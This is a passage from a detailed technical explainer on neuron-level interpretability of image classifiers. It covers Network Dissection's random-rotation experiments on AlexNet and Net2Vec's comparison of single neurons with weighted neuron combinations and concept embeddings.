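Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable neurons, but the networks also differ in how many neurons they have. The last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons, eight times as many as AlexNet's. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, VGG came first. The order also depends on the training data. In Bau and colleagues' chart, the VGG network trained on ImageNet comes below all three GoogLeNets, while the other VGG networks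 come above them.

Networks trained on scenes generally had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues think this is because scenes are made up of objects, so a network that has to recognise kitchens benefits from detecting stoves and sinks. Broden's labels may also contribute to the difference by suiting scene networks better, since all of its scene labels and many of its object and part labels come from ADE, a collection of scenes.

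A network's training task also affects which concepts its neurons match. The researchers tested AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. The network trained to predict sound had neurons that matched cars and heads, which both make noise, but their IoUs were only just above 0.06.

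Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365, a later collection with 365 kinds of scene. Of the 256 neurons in conv5, 139 kept their concept. In 109 of the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts had something visual in common, such as a shape, texture or colour. One neuron, for example, changed from white dogs to waterfalls, which share a colour. This fits the view that a neuron's label reflects what is useful for the task, but the label may also be a convenient name for a simpler visual pattern.

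Three more AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the count isn't an accident of one training run. Training without dropout, which switches off neurons at random, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the count considerably.

### Does a wider layer match more concepts?

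If a layer has too few neurons to give every concept its own, adding neurons should let it match more concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this by tripling the number of neurons in AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768. They also replaced the large layers that normally follow conv5 with an average of each neuron's activation map, which fed directly into the final prediction. After training on Places365, the new network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had many more unique detectors in conv5.

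The experiment changed both the number of neurons and the network's final layers, so the gain may not come from the extra neurons alone. In the new network, each neuron's average activation feeds directly into the prediction, which could by itself make neurons more likely to respond to recognisable things. Bau and colleagues didn't report a version with the new final layers and the original 256 neurons.

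A further increase to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons did not significantly raise the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require any more. The measure could also be responsible, because neurons beyond the first 768 might respond to things that Broden doesn't name or that the measure can't detect with its fixed mask size. The first increase in detectors is what one would expect if 256 neurons were too few for the concepts that AlexNet uses, but the plateau suggests that a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason why most of Broden's concepts have no neuron of their own.

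## What happens to the concept detectors when the axes are rotated at random?

In 2017, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet at random, and its number of unique detectors fell by about 80%. If random directions matched concepts as well as neurons do, the number should have stayed about the same. The result is the main evidence against the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions.

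### Two explanations for concept detectors

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses that could explain why some neurons clearly match concepts. The any-direction hypothesis (Hypothesis 1 in the paper) is that concepts appear along most directions in activation space. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default because it was the published finding at the time.

The special-basis hypothesis (Hypothesis 2) is that training aligns concepts with the neuron axes, so other directions rarely match a concept. Only this hypothesis predicts that a random rotation will lower the number of matches.

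In the 2017 paper, the any-direction hypothesis was that any direction "could" reveal a concept. Zhou and colleagues strengthened this to "would typically" in the extended version. Counting matches can refute only the stronger wording, because a few random directions that match concepts are enough to make the weaker one true.

### Drawing and scoring a random rotation

The experiment used conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, the same layer of 256 neurons that human raters had judged. A rotation of this layer needs 256 new directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If the researchers had drawn each direction independently, some would have partly overlapped, and the new axes would have described parts of the space twice and other parts poorly. They therefore drew a whole rotation at once, called Q, in two steps:

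1. Fill a grid of 256 by 256 cells with random numbers from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
2. Go through the columns in order. Subtract from each column whatever part of it lies along the earlier columns, then scale it to length 1. This procedure is called Gram–Schmidt.

The finished grid is Q. The paper describes Q as drawn uniformly from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, which means that every orientation is equally likely. If f(x) is the list of 256 neuron values at one position of image x, then Qf(x) is the list of 256 values on the new axes.

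Each new axis combines all 256 units in the layer. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, or 0.06. Around half the weights are negative, and the largest is usually only about 0.18.

Bau and colleagues then scored the new axes exactly as they had scored the neurons, setting a separate cut-off for each axis and running the same search through Broden's concepts.

### How many concepts the rotated axes matched

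The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives counts of 72 concepts before rotation and 18 after, a 75% drop. The thesis also repeats the 80% figure and doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a different random draw.

| Category | Concepts matched by neurons | Concepts matched by random axes |
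|---|---|---|
| Object | 32 | 5 |
| Scene | 6 | 1 |
| Part | 6 | 1 |
| Material | 2 | 1 |
| Texture | 25 | 10 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 18 |

Object detectors fell by 84% and texture detectors by only 60%. Raters had accepted most of the automatic labels for object neurons in this layer but rejected most of those for texture neurons. The steepest fall is therefore in a category with fairly reliable labels, which makes the result more convincing than the total alone would.

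The any-direction hypothesis also predicts that the rotated axes will match a different set of concepts. But in Bau's charts, 17 of the 18 concepts that the random axes matched are also on the neurons' list, and the exception, "polka-dotted", is close to "dotted", which the neurons matched. So the random axes matched a small part of the neurons' list and almost nothing new. The measure may explain part of the overlap, since some concepts in Broden are easier to match than others on any axes.

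A random mixture of trained neurons still carries some information about roads and cars, so the 18 remaining concepts are not just chance matches from a long search. Bau's examples also suggest that the scores fell less sharply than the number of detectors. The best-scoring neuron he shows matches "road" with an IoU of 0.16, while the best random axes he shows reach 0.09. Because the threshold is fixed, a detector at 0.06 that loses half its score is no longer counted, so a moderate fall in scores can greatly reduce the number of detectors.

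### Turning the axes part of the way

Bau and colleagues also tested smaller rotations, written Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation Q). In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns them by 30. In 256 dimensions, a rotation consists of separate turns in 128 planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α. The researchers found the planes with the Schur decomposition, a standard matrix technique.

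We can estimate how far the new axes are from the neurons after a fraction α of the rotation. The angles of a random rotation in this many dimensions are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the average weight of a new axis on the neuron it started from is about sin(πα)/(πα).

| α | Weight on the original neuron | Its share of the squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 88% |
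| 0.4 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 1 | about 0 | about 0% |

The number of unique detectors fell as α rose through these values, so axes matched concepts less often the further they were rotated from single neurons. Under the any-direction hypothesis, the number should have stayed level, because rotated axes would match concepts as well as the original ones.

### The rotated layer keeps all the information

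Reversing a rotation restores a network's output exactly, so lost information can't explain the lower count. Bau and colleagues put this in symbols. Write the whole network as g(f(x)), where f is everything up to conv5 and g is everything after it. Let r = Qf(x) be the rotated values, and define a new second half

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. Applying Q and then Qᵀ changes nothing, so

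g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

Yet at this layer the original network has four or five times as many unique detectors as the rotated one. Bau and colleagues conclude that a network's ability to classify images neither guarantees interpretable axes nor depends on them.

Because g′ undoes the rotation before it does anything else, its accuracy doesn't show whether a network could learn to use the rotated values. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places365, which classified 50.3% of images correctly, and froze it up to pool5, the step that shrinks conv5's activation maps. They then reset the three layers after pool5 and retrained them, once on the original values and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original values and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is small next to the gain from retraining, and the paper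 reports only one figure for each condition, so the gap isn't evidence of a real difference.

This outcome is expected because the layer after pool5 begins by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so changing its weights can compensate for any rotation. The check confirms that the later layers can work without the neuron axes. It can't explain why the earlier layers aligned concepts with those axes, because the researchers kept those layers frozen.

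The equal-information argument also holds only if the network reverses the rotation before the next ReLU. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when it doesn't. They took a small five-layer image classifier, rotated one layer's totals at random before ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers further. The network lost much more accuracy than it did when they only reordered and rescaled the neurons. Rotating the totals before ReLU changes which information ReLU deletes, and the later layers can't fully recover it.

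### How a direction can look coherent and still score low

Zhou and colleagues compared the best neuron for each of five concepts with the best rotated axis for the same concept. For most concepts, the neuron had the higher IoU and the clearer top images. For "head", however, the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU across Broden was lower than the neuron's. Someone judging by eye from a few top images, as in the 2013 experiment, could easily have missed this difference.

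A hypothetical layer of 100 neurons shows how this can happen. Each neuron perfectly matches a different concept. It has the value 10 at 0.5% of image positions and zero everywhere else, and no two neurons are active at the same position.

On a random direction, all the positions of one concept have the same value, which is 10 times the direction's weight on that concept's neuron. The concept with the largest weight therefore has the highest values, and its positions make up exactly the top 0.5%. The direction's mask covers all of that concept and nothing else, so every random direction in this layer detects a concept with an IoU of 1.

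Even so, the number of unique detectors falls when the axes are rotated. Each of the 100 new axes detects the concept it weights most heavily, and some axes will detect the same concept. The chance that a given axis misses a given concept is 0.99, so if we treat the axes as independent, which is nearly right, the chance that all 100 miss it is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The rotated layer would then match roughly 63 concepts instead of 100. The number of unique detectors can therefore fall by 37% even when random directions detect concepts perfectly.

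Duplicates of this kind are unlikely to explain the AlexNet result. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 axes, and its neurons matched only 72 concepts between them. If every rotated axis had matched one of those 72, with equal chances for each, the expected number of different concepts would be

72 × (1 − (71/72)²⁵⁶) ≈ 70

Bau counted 18. Duplicates alone could bring the number that low only if the axes strongly favoured a few concepts.

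Real neurons respond more strongly at some positions than at others. Suppose that each neuron's value now varies evenly from 0 to 10 across its own positions, and that a direction's five largest weights are those in the table, with all the others at 0.16 or below. These weights are typical of a random direction over 100 neurons.

| Weight on the concept's neuron | Highest value the concept reaches | Share of the direction's mask |
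|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 0.22 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 0.17 | 1.7 | 6% |

The cut-off for the top 0.5% is now about 1.6, and a strong response to any of the five concepts exceeds it. The mask therefore includes regions from all five, and its IoU with the leading concept falls from 1 to 0.22.

The highest values still come from the leading concept, the only one that can exceed 2.2. It does so at 12% of its positions, which are the top 6,000 in a collection of ten million. Someone who looked at the top 60 images would see a single concept and might call the direction a clean detector, although almost two-thirds of the direction's mask lies outside that concept.

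In the invented layer, an IoU of 0.22 is still well above the threshold of 0.04, but AlexNet's neurons start much closer to that threshold. The dog neuron in the earlier example had 3,000 of its 5,000 mask pixels on dogs and an IoU of 0.058. If mixing left only 36% of those 3,000 pixels on dogs, the IoU would drop to about 0.02 and the axis would no longer count as a dog detector.

Concepts that appear together make the mixing worse. If two neurons with weights of 0.15 and 0.14 are both fully active at one position, the value there is 2.9, which is more than the leading concept can reach alone. Even the top images might then show a combination with no name. Such overlaps are common in real photographs, because the same spot can show an animal, its fur and the colour brown.

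The coherent rows reported in 2013 and the large drop reported in 2017 can therefore both be real. The "head" axis behaves as it would if AlexNet's rotated axes mixed concepts in this way, though an invented layer can't prove that they do.

### Repetitions on other networks

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365 and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell substantially in both. They attribute the larger drop in the Places365 network to its having more detectors to begin with. The repetitions make it implausible that an unlucky choice of Q caused the drops, but they all use the same 2012 network design. Bau's thesis presents the same AlexNet experiment rather than a rotation test on a newer classifier.

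Godfrey and colleagues extended the test to three other networks trained on ImageNet. The first was ResNet-50, which they tested at the output of a residual block. Each such block adds its result to its input and applies ReLU to the sum. The second was a modified ResNet-50 that they trained without that final ReLU, and the third was ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that also has no ReLU at that point. They kept Broden, the 0.5% cut-off and the IoU threshold of 0.04, but reported the share of axes that matched any concept instead of the number of different concepts.

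| Network | ReLU on the block's output? | Share of axes matching a concept as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays level |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

The ResNet-50 result strengthens the AlexNet finding because two axes that match the same concept both count towards this share, so duplicates can't lower it. Batch normalisation had lowered AlexNet's count, and Bau and colleagues suspected that its rescaling lets a network rotate its axes freely during training. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, but its neurons still did better than random axes, so any such freedom must be incomplete.

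The other two networks show that the neurons' advantage isn't universal. In ConvNeXt, random axes matched concepts more often than neurons did, the opposite of what the special-basis hypothesis predicts. Godfrey and colleagues had expected the advantage only in networks with ReLU, because of how ReLU acts on the axes.

Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ReLU, because they trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but used ready-made weights for the other two networks. The networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer matching axes before any rotation, so the number had less room to fall, though that can't explain a rise. Inside the residual blocks, the share of matching axes also tended to rise with rotation. The main text reports this for the modified network, and the appendix seems to include the ordinary ResNet-50. If it does, the neurons' advantage may vary between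 layers of a single network.

The result is well established for AlexNet and holds for the output of ResNet-50's blocks. Nobody seems to have published a repetition with the same score on newer vision networks in 2025 or 2026, so it may not carry over to the image models people use now.

### Random axes are not the best axes

Bau and colleagues describe their finding as "inconsistent with hypothesis 1 and consistent with hypothesis 2". The evidence is much stronger for the first half. A fall of 75% to 80% is hard to reconcile with the idea that any direction in AlexNet's conv5 is as good as a neuron. But the special-basis hypothesis is that the neuron axes divide up what the network has learned in a meaningful way, which is a stronger claim than that neurons beat random axes.

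Some other set of axes might match far more concepts than the neurons do, but random rotations would almost certainly not have come close to it, because a random direction in 256 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Using a different measure on language models, de Varda and colleagues found that neurons did better than random axes but much worse than the best rotation they could fit.

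In his thesis, Bau presents the experiment as a test of the dense distributed code, an idea from neuroscience that concepts exist only in patterns across a whole population of neurons. If so, a single neuron seems selective only because any mixture of neurons would seem selective too. He concludes that single neurons match human concepts imperfectly, but much better than arbitrary mixtures do.

The result is also consistent with a concept being represented by a small group of neurons, rather than by a single neuron or a pattern across the whole layer. Suppose that "dog" depends on five neurons, each matching it moderately well. A random rotation would combine those five with 251 others on every axis, and the dog detectors would probably disappear just as they would if "dog" depended on a single neuron. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify groups of neurons that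 jointly represent a concept.

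## How does Net2Vec test whether a concept needs several neurons?

Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument implies that some concepts share neurons, but it doesn't show which ones, or how many neurons each concept uses. To find out, they took each concept in Broden, picked the one neuron that matched it best, fitted a weighted combination of all the neurons in the layer to the same concept, and compared the two on images they had held back.

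Most of Net2Vec's results come from an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs. This version has 64 neurons in conv1 and 256 in conv5.

### The best single neuron for a concept

Net2Vec borrows its neuron masks from Network Dissection. Neuron k marks the positions where its activation exceeds T_k, the cut-off that only its top 0.5% of values pass. But the search runs the other way, from a concept c to its best neuron:

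k*(c) = arg max IoU(c, M_k), over all neurons k, on the training images

Fong and Vedaldi then report the IoU of neuron k* on separate validation images. Using separate images matters because the highest score among 256 neurons may be partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to new images. This method selects a best neuron for every concept, even when the match is poor.

Net2Vec lists three small changes to Network Dissection's procedure, such as applying the cut-off before enlarging the activation map. Another difference affects the scores more. Net2Vec computes the IoU for "dog" only on images that contain a dog. If a dog neuron also responds to cats, Network Dissection lowers its score for every cat it marks in an image with object labels, while Net2Vec lowers it only for cats in images that also contain a dog. This makes an IoU of 0.2 easier to reach in Net2Vec, so the two sets of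 scores aren't comparable.

This comparison, which Fong and Vedaldi call segmentation, covers 682 concepts. It leaves out scenes and textures because their labels apply to the whole image.

### A weighted vote among neurons

The combination decides for each position whether it belongs to the concept:

M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

The term 1[A_k(x) > T_k] equals 1 if neuron k's activation exceeds its cut-off at that position and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has a weight w_k, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the weighted sum of these terms to a value between 0 and 1. The mask includes the position if this value is above ½, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is above zero.

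In this formula, a neuron that passes its cut-off counts toward the concept if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative. The neuron contributes the same amount whether it barely passes the cut-off or far exceeds it. This makes w a direction in the space of these yes-or-no values, not in activation space.

A made-up example shows why several neurons might do better than one. A dog covers 20 positions of an image and lies next to a patterned cushion. Neuron A fires on the 10 positions of the dog's front half and on two cushion positions. Neuron B fires on the 10 positions of the rear half and on two other cushion positions. Neuron C fires only on those four cushion positions.

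| What the position shows | A fires | B fires | C fires | Sum with weights (1, 1, −2) | σ of the sum | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's front half (10 positions) | Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Dog's rear half (10) | No | Yes | No | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Cushion (2) | Yes | No | Yes | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Cushion (2) | No | Yes | Yes | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Everything else | No | No | No | 0 | 0.50 | No |

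Neuron A's mask shares 10 positions with the dog, and the mask and the dog together cover 22, so the neuron's IoU is 10/22, or 0.45. Neuron B has the same score. If A and B each get a weight of 1 and C gets 0, the combined mask covers the whole dog and four cushion positions, and the IoU rises to 20/24, or 0.83. Giving C a weight of −2 removes the cushion positions from the mask and raises the IoU to 1.

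How many neurons a concept needs depends partly on how people define it. By Net2Vec's measure, "dog" needs three neurons in this layer. But if the labels had included "front half of a dog", neuron A alone would have matched that concept almost perfectly.

The formula has no constant term, so any neuron with a positive weight can put a position in the mask by firing alone. A combination therefore can't require two neurons to fire together, as a detector for "fur and snout" would have to. It can only join the areas that different neurons mark and remove parts of them.

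Net2Vec's code also draws masks slightly differently for single neurons and for combinations. Fong and Vedaldi built it on a program released by Bau and colleagues. The code enlarges a neuron's grid of zeros and ones by interpolation, which produces fractions around the edge of each active area. For a single neuron, it keeps pixels above 0.5. For a combination, the plotting script keeps pixels where σ is above 0.5, which means every pixel with a positive weighted sum. If the scoring followed the same rule, a combination's mask would be larger even when only one neuron had a weight. An isolated active position would cover about 0.6 of a grid cell for the single neuron and 4 cells for the combination. Most concepts are much larger than a neuron's mask, so larger masks would usually score better, and this difference might explain part of the combinations' advantage.

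### Fitting the weights

The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which Fong and Vedaldi print as

−(1/N) Σ [α · M · L + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L)]

Here L is 1 for pixels that people labelled with the concept and 0 for all others, N is the number of training images that contain the concept, and the sum runs over their pixels. The value 1 − α is the average share of an image that the concept covers. If dogs cover 5% of an image on average, α is 0.95 and each dog pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Without this weighting, a mask that left out the dog would still classify about 95% of the pixels correctly.

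The paper calls this formula binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard loss, but the printed formula lacks the logarithms of M and 1 − M that cross-entropy contains. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, print the logarithms in the loss for a different task and refer back to the main paper for this one. The formula could be a misprint. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, use it as printed, without logarithms, and call it "pseudo-BCE".

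The logarithms matter most for pixels that the combination gets badly wrong. Suppose M is 0.01 on a dog pixel, where it should be close to 1. With logarithms, that pixel pushes the weighted sum up in proportion to 1 − M, or 0.99. Without them, the push is proportional to M(1 − M), or 0.0099, which is a hundred times weaker. The pixels with the largest errors then have almost no influence on the weights, which can settle far from the best solution.

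Mikriukov and colleagues saw such failures when they used this loss to fit weights to one image at a time. In one layer of YOLOv5, an object detector, 73% of the fits ended with an IoU of zero when all weights started at 1, compared with 22% when they started at 0. In one layer of DETR, also an object detector, 97% failed when the weights started at 1. These rates don't apply to Net2Vec, which fits many images at once. But if Fong and Vedaldi did use the loss they printed, some of their combinations probably score lower than the best combination would.

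### Whole images and smaller groups of neurons

The second task, classification, asks only whether a concept appears somewhere in the image. For this, Fong and Vedaldi average each neuron's activation map into one number, Ā_k, and fit

f(x; w, b) = σ(b + Σ w_k · Ā_k(x))

This version uses the activations without a cut-off and includes a constant term b. It also covers scenes and textures, which brings the number of concepts to 1,189. Half of the validation images for each concept contain it, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

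To test how many neurons a concept needs, Net2Vec ranks the neurons by the absolute value of their fitted weights, keeps the top F, and fits new weights for those. It tries values of F from 1 to 224 for segmentation and from 1 to 128 for classification.

In the classification task, the case F = 1 also serves as the single-neuron baseline. It uses the neuron with the largest weight in a combination, which needn't be the best one alone, because the weight depends partly on the scale of the neuron's activations, and that scale differs between neurons. In the lists in Fong and Vedaldi's supplement, one neuron in conv5 ranked first for more than 100 concepts, including ski resorts, bookcases and elephants. As an elephant detector it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A search through all 256 neurons would probably have found better ones, so the classification results are likely to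 exaggerate the advantage of combinations. The segmentation task doesn't have this problem, because Fong and Vedaldi searched through all the neurons for it.

### How often the combination wins

The table gives the share of concepts for which the fitted combination did at least as well as the single neuron on the validation images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
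| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages include ties and narrow wins, but many of the wins were large. For some colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as the best neuron. The largest gains across all concepts were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy.

In conv5, the combination did worse than a single neuron on about 24% of the segmentation concepts, or some 166 of the 682. Fong and Vedaldi found problems with the fitting in these cases, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that these concepts have a neuron of their own. Some of the concepts had too few examples, mostly between 10 and 100 training images, so the weights fit accidental features of those images. The others were tiny, with an average size below 1% of the image.

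Tiny objects are hard for two reasons. First, AlexNet's conv5 map is 13 by 13, so each position corresponds to about 0.6% of the image, and a tiny object may occupy only one or two positions. Second, the size weighting means that a few pixels can greatly change all the learned weights. If a concept covers 0.5% of the image, each of its pixels counts 199 times as much as a background pixel.

Coarse maps can't explain the whole trend in the table, though. In AlexNet, conv3, conv4 and conv5 have maps of the same size, yet the share of wins falls from 84.0% in conv3 to 75.7% in conv5. Single neurons may be harder to beat in later layers, which would fit the larger number of object detectors that Network Dissection finds there.

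The classification failures came from a shortage of positive training images. Of the 133 failures in conv5, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 such images, and all but one involved concepts with fewer than 100.

If the combination outperforms the best single neuron, that doesn't prove the concept is spread over many neurons either. One neuron might account for nearly all of the combination's performance, with the others adding only small improvements. The experiments with smaller groups of neurons are more informative about this.

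### How many neurons does a concept need?

In conv5, the average segmentation score peaked at 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Sixteen neurons are about 6% of the layer, which suggests that a small group of neurons represents an object such as "dog", rather than one neuron or the whole layer. In the classification task, performance stopped improving at around 50 neurons for most categories and around 15 for scenes.

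Individual concepts varied widely around these averages. Fong and Vedaldi plot separate curves for 20 common objects. Scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as neurons were added, while those for "bird" and "cow" peaked at a small number and then declined slightly. "Bottle" and "chair" scored best with a single neuron, but their scores were low throughout. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the low scores to overfitting and to the mix of datasets those two labels came from.

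The peak at 8 neurons shows where the difficulty of fitting another weight starts to outweigh its benefit. It doesn't mean that the network uses exactly eight neurons for a material. With a perfect fit, extra neurons could never lower the score on the training images, since their weights could stay at zero. But scores for parts and materials dropped after the peak, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to training becoming less stable with more weights to fit.

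The figure of 128 for colours seems high, since colours are the simplest concepts in Broden. The fixed cut-off may explain it. Each neuron marks only 0.5% of positions, and an average colour fills about 9% of all pixels, so covering one would take at least 18 neurons. Any large concept needs several neurons under this cut-off, however the network represents it. But classification has no cut-off and still needs more than one neuron for most concepts, so the cut-off can't explain the whole result.

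### Other networks

Fong and Vedaldi repeated both tasks on the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using one version of each network trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places365. They also tested five AlexNets trained without human labels. For example, one was trained by tracking moving patches through videos, and another by predicting sounds.

Combinations of neurons improved on the best single neuron by a factor of 2 to 4 in the networks trained on labels, and by a factor of 5 to 6 in those trained without labels. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more neurons. This is plausible, but a ratio can also be high because the best neuron's score is low. A rise in IoU from 0.02 to 0.10 is a factor of five, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 is only a factor of three, although it adds more than twice as much. Bau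 and colleagues had already found few object detectors in AlexNets trained without labels, so the best neurons there probably had low scores.

The size of the activation map also affected the segmentation results. GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a 7-by-7 map, did worse than VGG-16. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14-by-14 map, the same size as VGG-16's, did better than VGG-16. Segmentation scores therefore depend on how finely a layer divides up the image as well as how well it represents concepts.

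### Neurons that serve several concepts

Besides testing whether a single neuron fully captures a concept, Fong and Vedaldi checked whether each neuron captures only one concept. They counted the concepts for which each neuron was the best match.

Around 15% of the 64 neurons in conv1 were each the best match for 20 or more of the 682 segmentation concepts, compared with about 11 per neuron if the concepts were spread evenly. In every layer except conv1, many neurons were not the best match for any concept.

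Counting the concepts for which a neuron is the best match overstates how many it encodes, because even the best match can be very poor. One neuron in conv5 was the best match for 22 concepts. Its validation IoU was 0.14 for "bookcase", 0.005 for "refrigerator", and zero for "file cabinet".

Fong and Vedaldi therefore also list the 13 neurons in conv5 that reached an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept on both the training and the validation images. The table shows four of them.

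| Neuron | Concepts and validation IoU | What they may have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 | The torso of a farm animal |
| 130 | Cat 0.26, dog 0.15 | Small furry animals |
| 32 | Swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 | Perhaps a colour |
| 248 | Labyrinth 0.28, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15 | Circular or swirling patterns |

The descriptions of neurons 66 and 248 are Fong and Vedaldi's, and the other two are guesses from the concept names. Each neuron may respond to one coherent thing that Broden has no label for. A neuron for farm animals' torsos responds to more than sheep, but the things it responds to are related, unlike the cat faces and fronts of cars that activate the polysemantic neuron.

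The way Net2Vec computes IoU makes it easy to find neurons that several concepts share. It computes the "sheep" score only on pictures that contain sheep, so neuron 66's score does not drop when it responds to horses in other pictures. Network Dissection would lower the score for those responses.

### Images on which the best neuron finds nothing

The overall IoU adds up pixels from many images, which can hide how well a neuron does on a single image. When Fong and Vedaldi computed a separate IoU for each image, they found that the best neuron for "dog" scored zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation never exceeded the cut-off anywhere in the picture.

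The overall IoU does count images in which the neuron misses the dog, although Net2Vec says it doesn't. In the paper's formula, each missed dog adds to the area in the denominator. But the overall IoU can't show whether the neuron marks a small part of every dog or marks some dogs well and misses others completely. The per-image scores suggest the second pattern for many dogs.

This led Fong and Vedaldi to propose a fairer way of displaying results. They ranked the images with a score above zero and showed one from each tenth of the ranking, instead of only the images that activate a neuron most. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination's masks were informative in most of these images, including the lowest-ranked, while the single neuron's masks made sense only nearer the top of the ranking.

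The images that activate a neuron most may not show the concept it matches best. Neuron 96 was the best match for "train" in conv5, but Fong and Vedaldi report that the first picture of a train ranked only 27th among its top images. The combination's top images were mostly trains, along with some buses and a washing machine that looked rather like one.

### What the weights reveal about single neurons

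A neuron that matches a concept well by itself should get a large weight in the combination. Fong and Vedaldi tested this for each concept by comparing every neuron's own IoU with its weight, treating negative weights as zero. The two had a statistically significant correlation for 82.47% of the segmentation concepts in conv5 and 47.33% in conv1.

With 256 neurons, a correlation of only about 0.16 is significant at the level Net2Vec uses. So the 82.47% shows that some link exists for most concepts, but not that the link is strong. It looks strong for "dog" and "airplane", which Net2Vec plots. The percentage rises from conv1 to conv5 partly because conv1 has only 64 neurons, so a correlation there must reach about 0.32 to be significant.

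The neurons that Network Dissection would label "dog" tend to be the ones that Net2Vec relies on to find dogs. Fong and Vedaldi suggest two ways to measure how much one neuron contributes to a concept. One is the neuron's share of the total weight, ignoring signs. The other is the best neuron's IoU divided by the combination's IoU. If the best neuron scored 0.15 and the combination 0.45, the ratio would be one third.

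### Concepts as vectors

Fong and Vedaldi call a concept's fitted weights, one per neuron, its concept embedding. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and measured the similarity of two concepts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A cosine of 1 means the scaled weights are identical, and 0 means the embeddings are perpendicular.

| Concept | Nearest in segmentation | Nearest in classification |
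|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat (0.81), horse (0.73) | Muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) |
| Wheel | Bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66) | Headlight (0.66), car (0.53) |
| Bedroom | Not tested | Headboard (0.90), bed (0.85) |

In segmentation, the embedding for "dog" is closest to those of other animals, which look similar, while in classification it is closest to those of dog parts, which appear in the same pictures. An embedding therefore reflects the task used to fit it as well as the network. The segmentation weights for "dog" are fitted only on pictures with dogs in them, so in most cases nothing in the fitting made them differ from the weights for "cat".

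Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept embeddings, as people do with word vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" was closest to "plant", followed by "flower".

These examples are appealing but weak evidence. The cosine for "sky" was only 0.17, while a random vector of 256 numbers compared with 682 others would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 with the closest one. The result is persuasive because the matched concept has a sensible name, not because of its score. The paper gives four such sums and no success rate, whereas Mikolov and colleagues tested word vectors on thousands of questions.

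Fong and Vedaldi also grouped similar embeddings together. One of the 50 segmentation groups contained dogs, cats, horses, sheep, cows and elephants, along with ears, tails and fur. Another contained more than 100 concepts with little in common, such as knives, pulpits and fog banks. Many of these are small or rare in Broden, so their weights may reflect poor fitting more than they reflect the network.

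### One neuron, sixteen neurons or all of them

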